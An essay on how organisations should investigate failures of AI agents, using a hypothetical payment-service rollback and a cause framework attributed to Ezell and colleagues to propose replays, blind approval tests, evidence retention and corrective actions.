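Suppose the agent proposes rolling back release 52 of the payment service and the engineer approves. Payments go from slow to failing, because release 52 had changed the format of stored payments and release 51 can't read the newest ones. A hurried review might blame the engineer for approving the rollback, which usually leads to a reminder to read more carefully, or the AI for proposing it, which usually leads to waiting for a better model. Public argument over the AWS outage of December 2025 stalled on a similar question, whether to blame access controls or the AI tool.

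Ezell and colleagues offer a better starting point, based on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They group the causes of an agent's failure into three types. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available at the time. System factors are the fixed parts of the agent, such as its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. The framework is a proposal, and it is useful because investigators who follow it keep looking after they find the first mistake.

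In the payment example, the agent made a cognitive error when it missed the change of format. The context helps explain the error, because the release log had no field for formats and the only mention of the change was on the third page of the release notes. Investigators might also find a system factor, such as software that cuts off long documents after two pages, which would have caused even a better model to miss the warning.

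Reviewers have to examine the people and the organisation in the same way. They should find out why the approval gate had no check for stored formats, and whether somebody accepted that gap or nobody had noticed it. The log should show whether the preview mentioned the format and how long the engineer had to read the preview.

Two experiments can test the explanations. The team can replay the incident ten times with the original data and no write access. If the agent proposes the same rollback in nine of the ten runs, the fault is systematic and will probably recur. The team can also show the original approval screen, mixed with some harmless requests, to five engineers who haven't heard about the incident. If four of them also approve the rollback, it is hard to argue that any competent engineer would have refused. Five people are a small sample, but their decisions can help reveal hindsight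 bias.

Some of the evidence may belong to the supplier, including the model's standing instructions and its chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain such information and give it to investigators on request. A customer should write this requirement into the contract, because a supplier has little reason to volunteer evidence against its own product after an outage.

The review should also cover near misses, such as a dangerous deletion that the gate blocked, since the next one may take a form the gate doesn't detect. Failures that cause no outage deserve the same attention, because a virtual agent can give wrong advice for weeks without prompting anyone to investigate.

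Every finding needs a change, a person responsible for it and a date. After the failed rollback, the payments team might add a format check to the gate, and the knowledge owner might move format changes to the top of the release notes. The supplier would have to stop its software from cutting documents short. The accountable owner should limit the agent to read-only investigation of release faults until the gate blocks the rollback in a replay of the incident.
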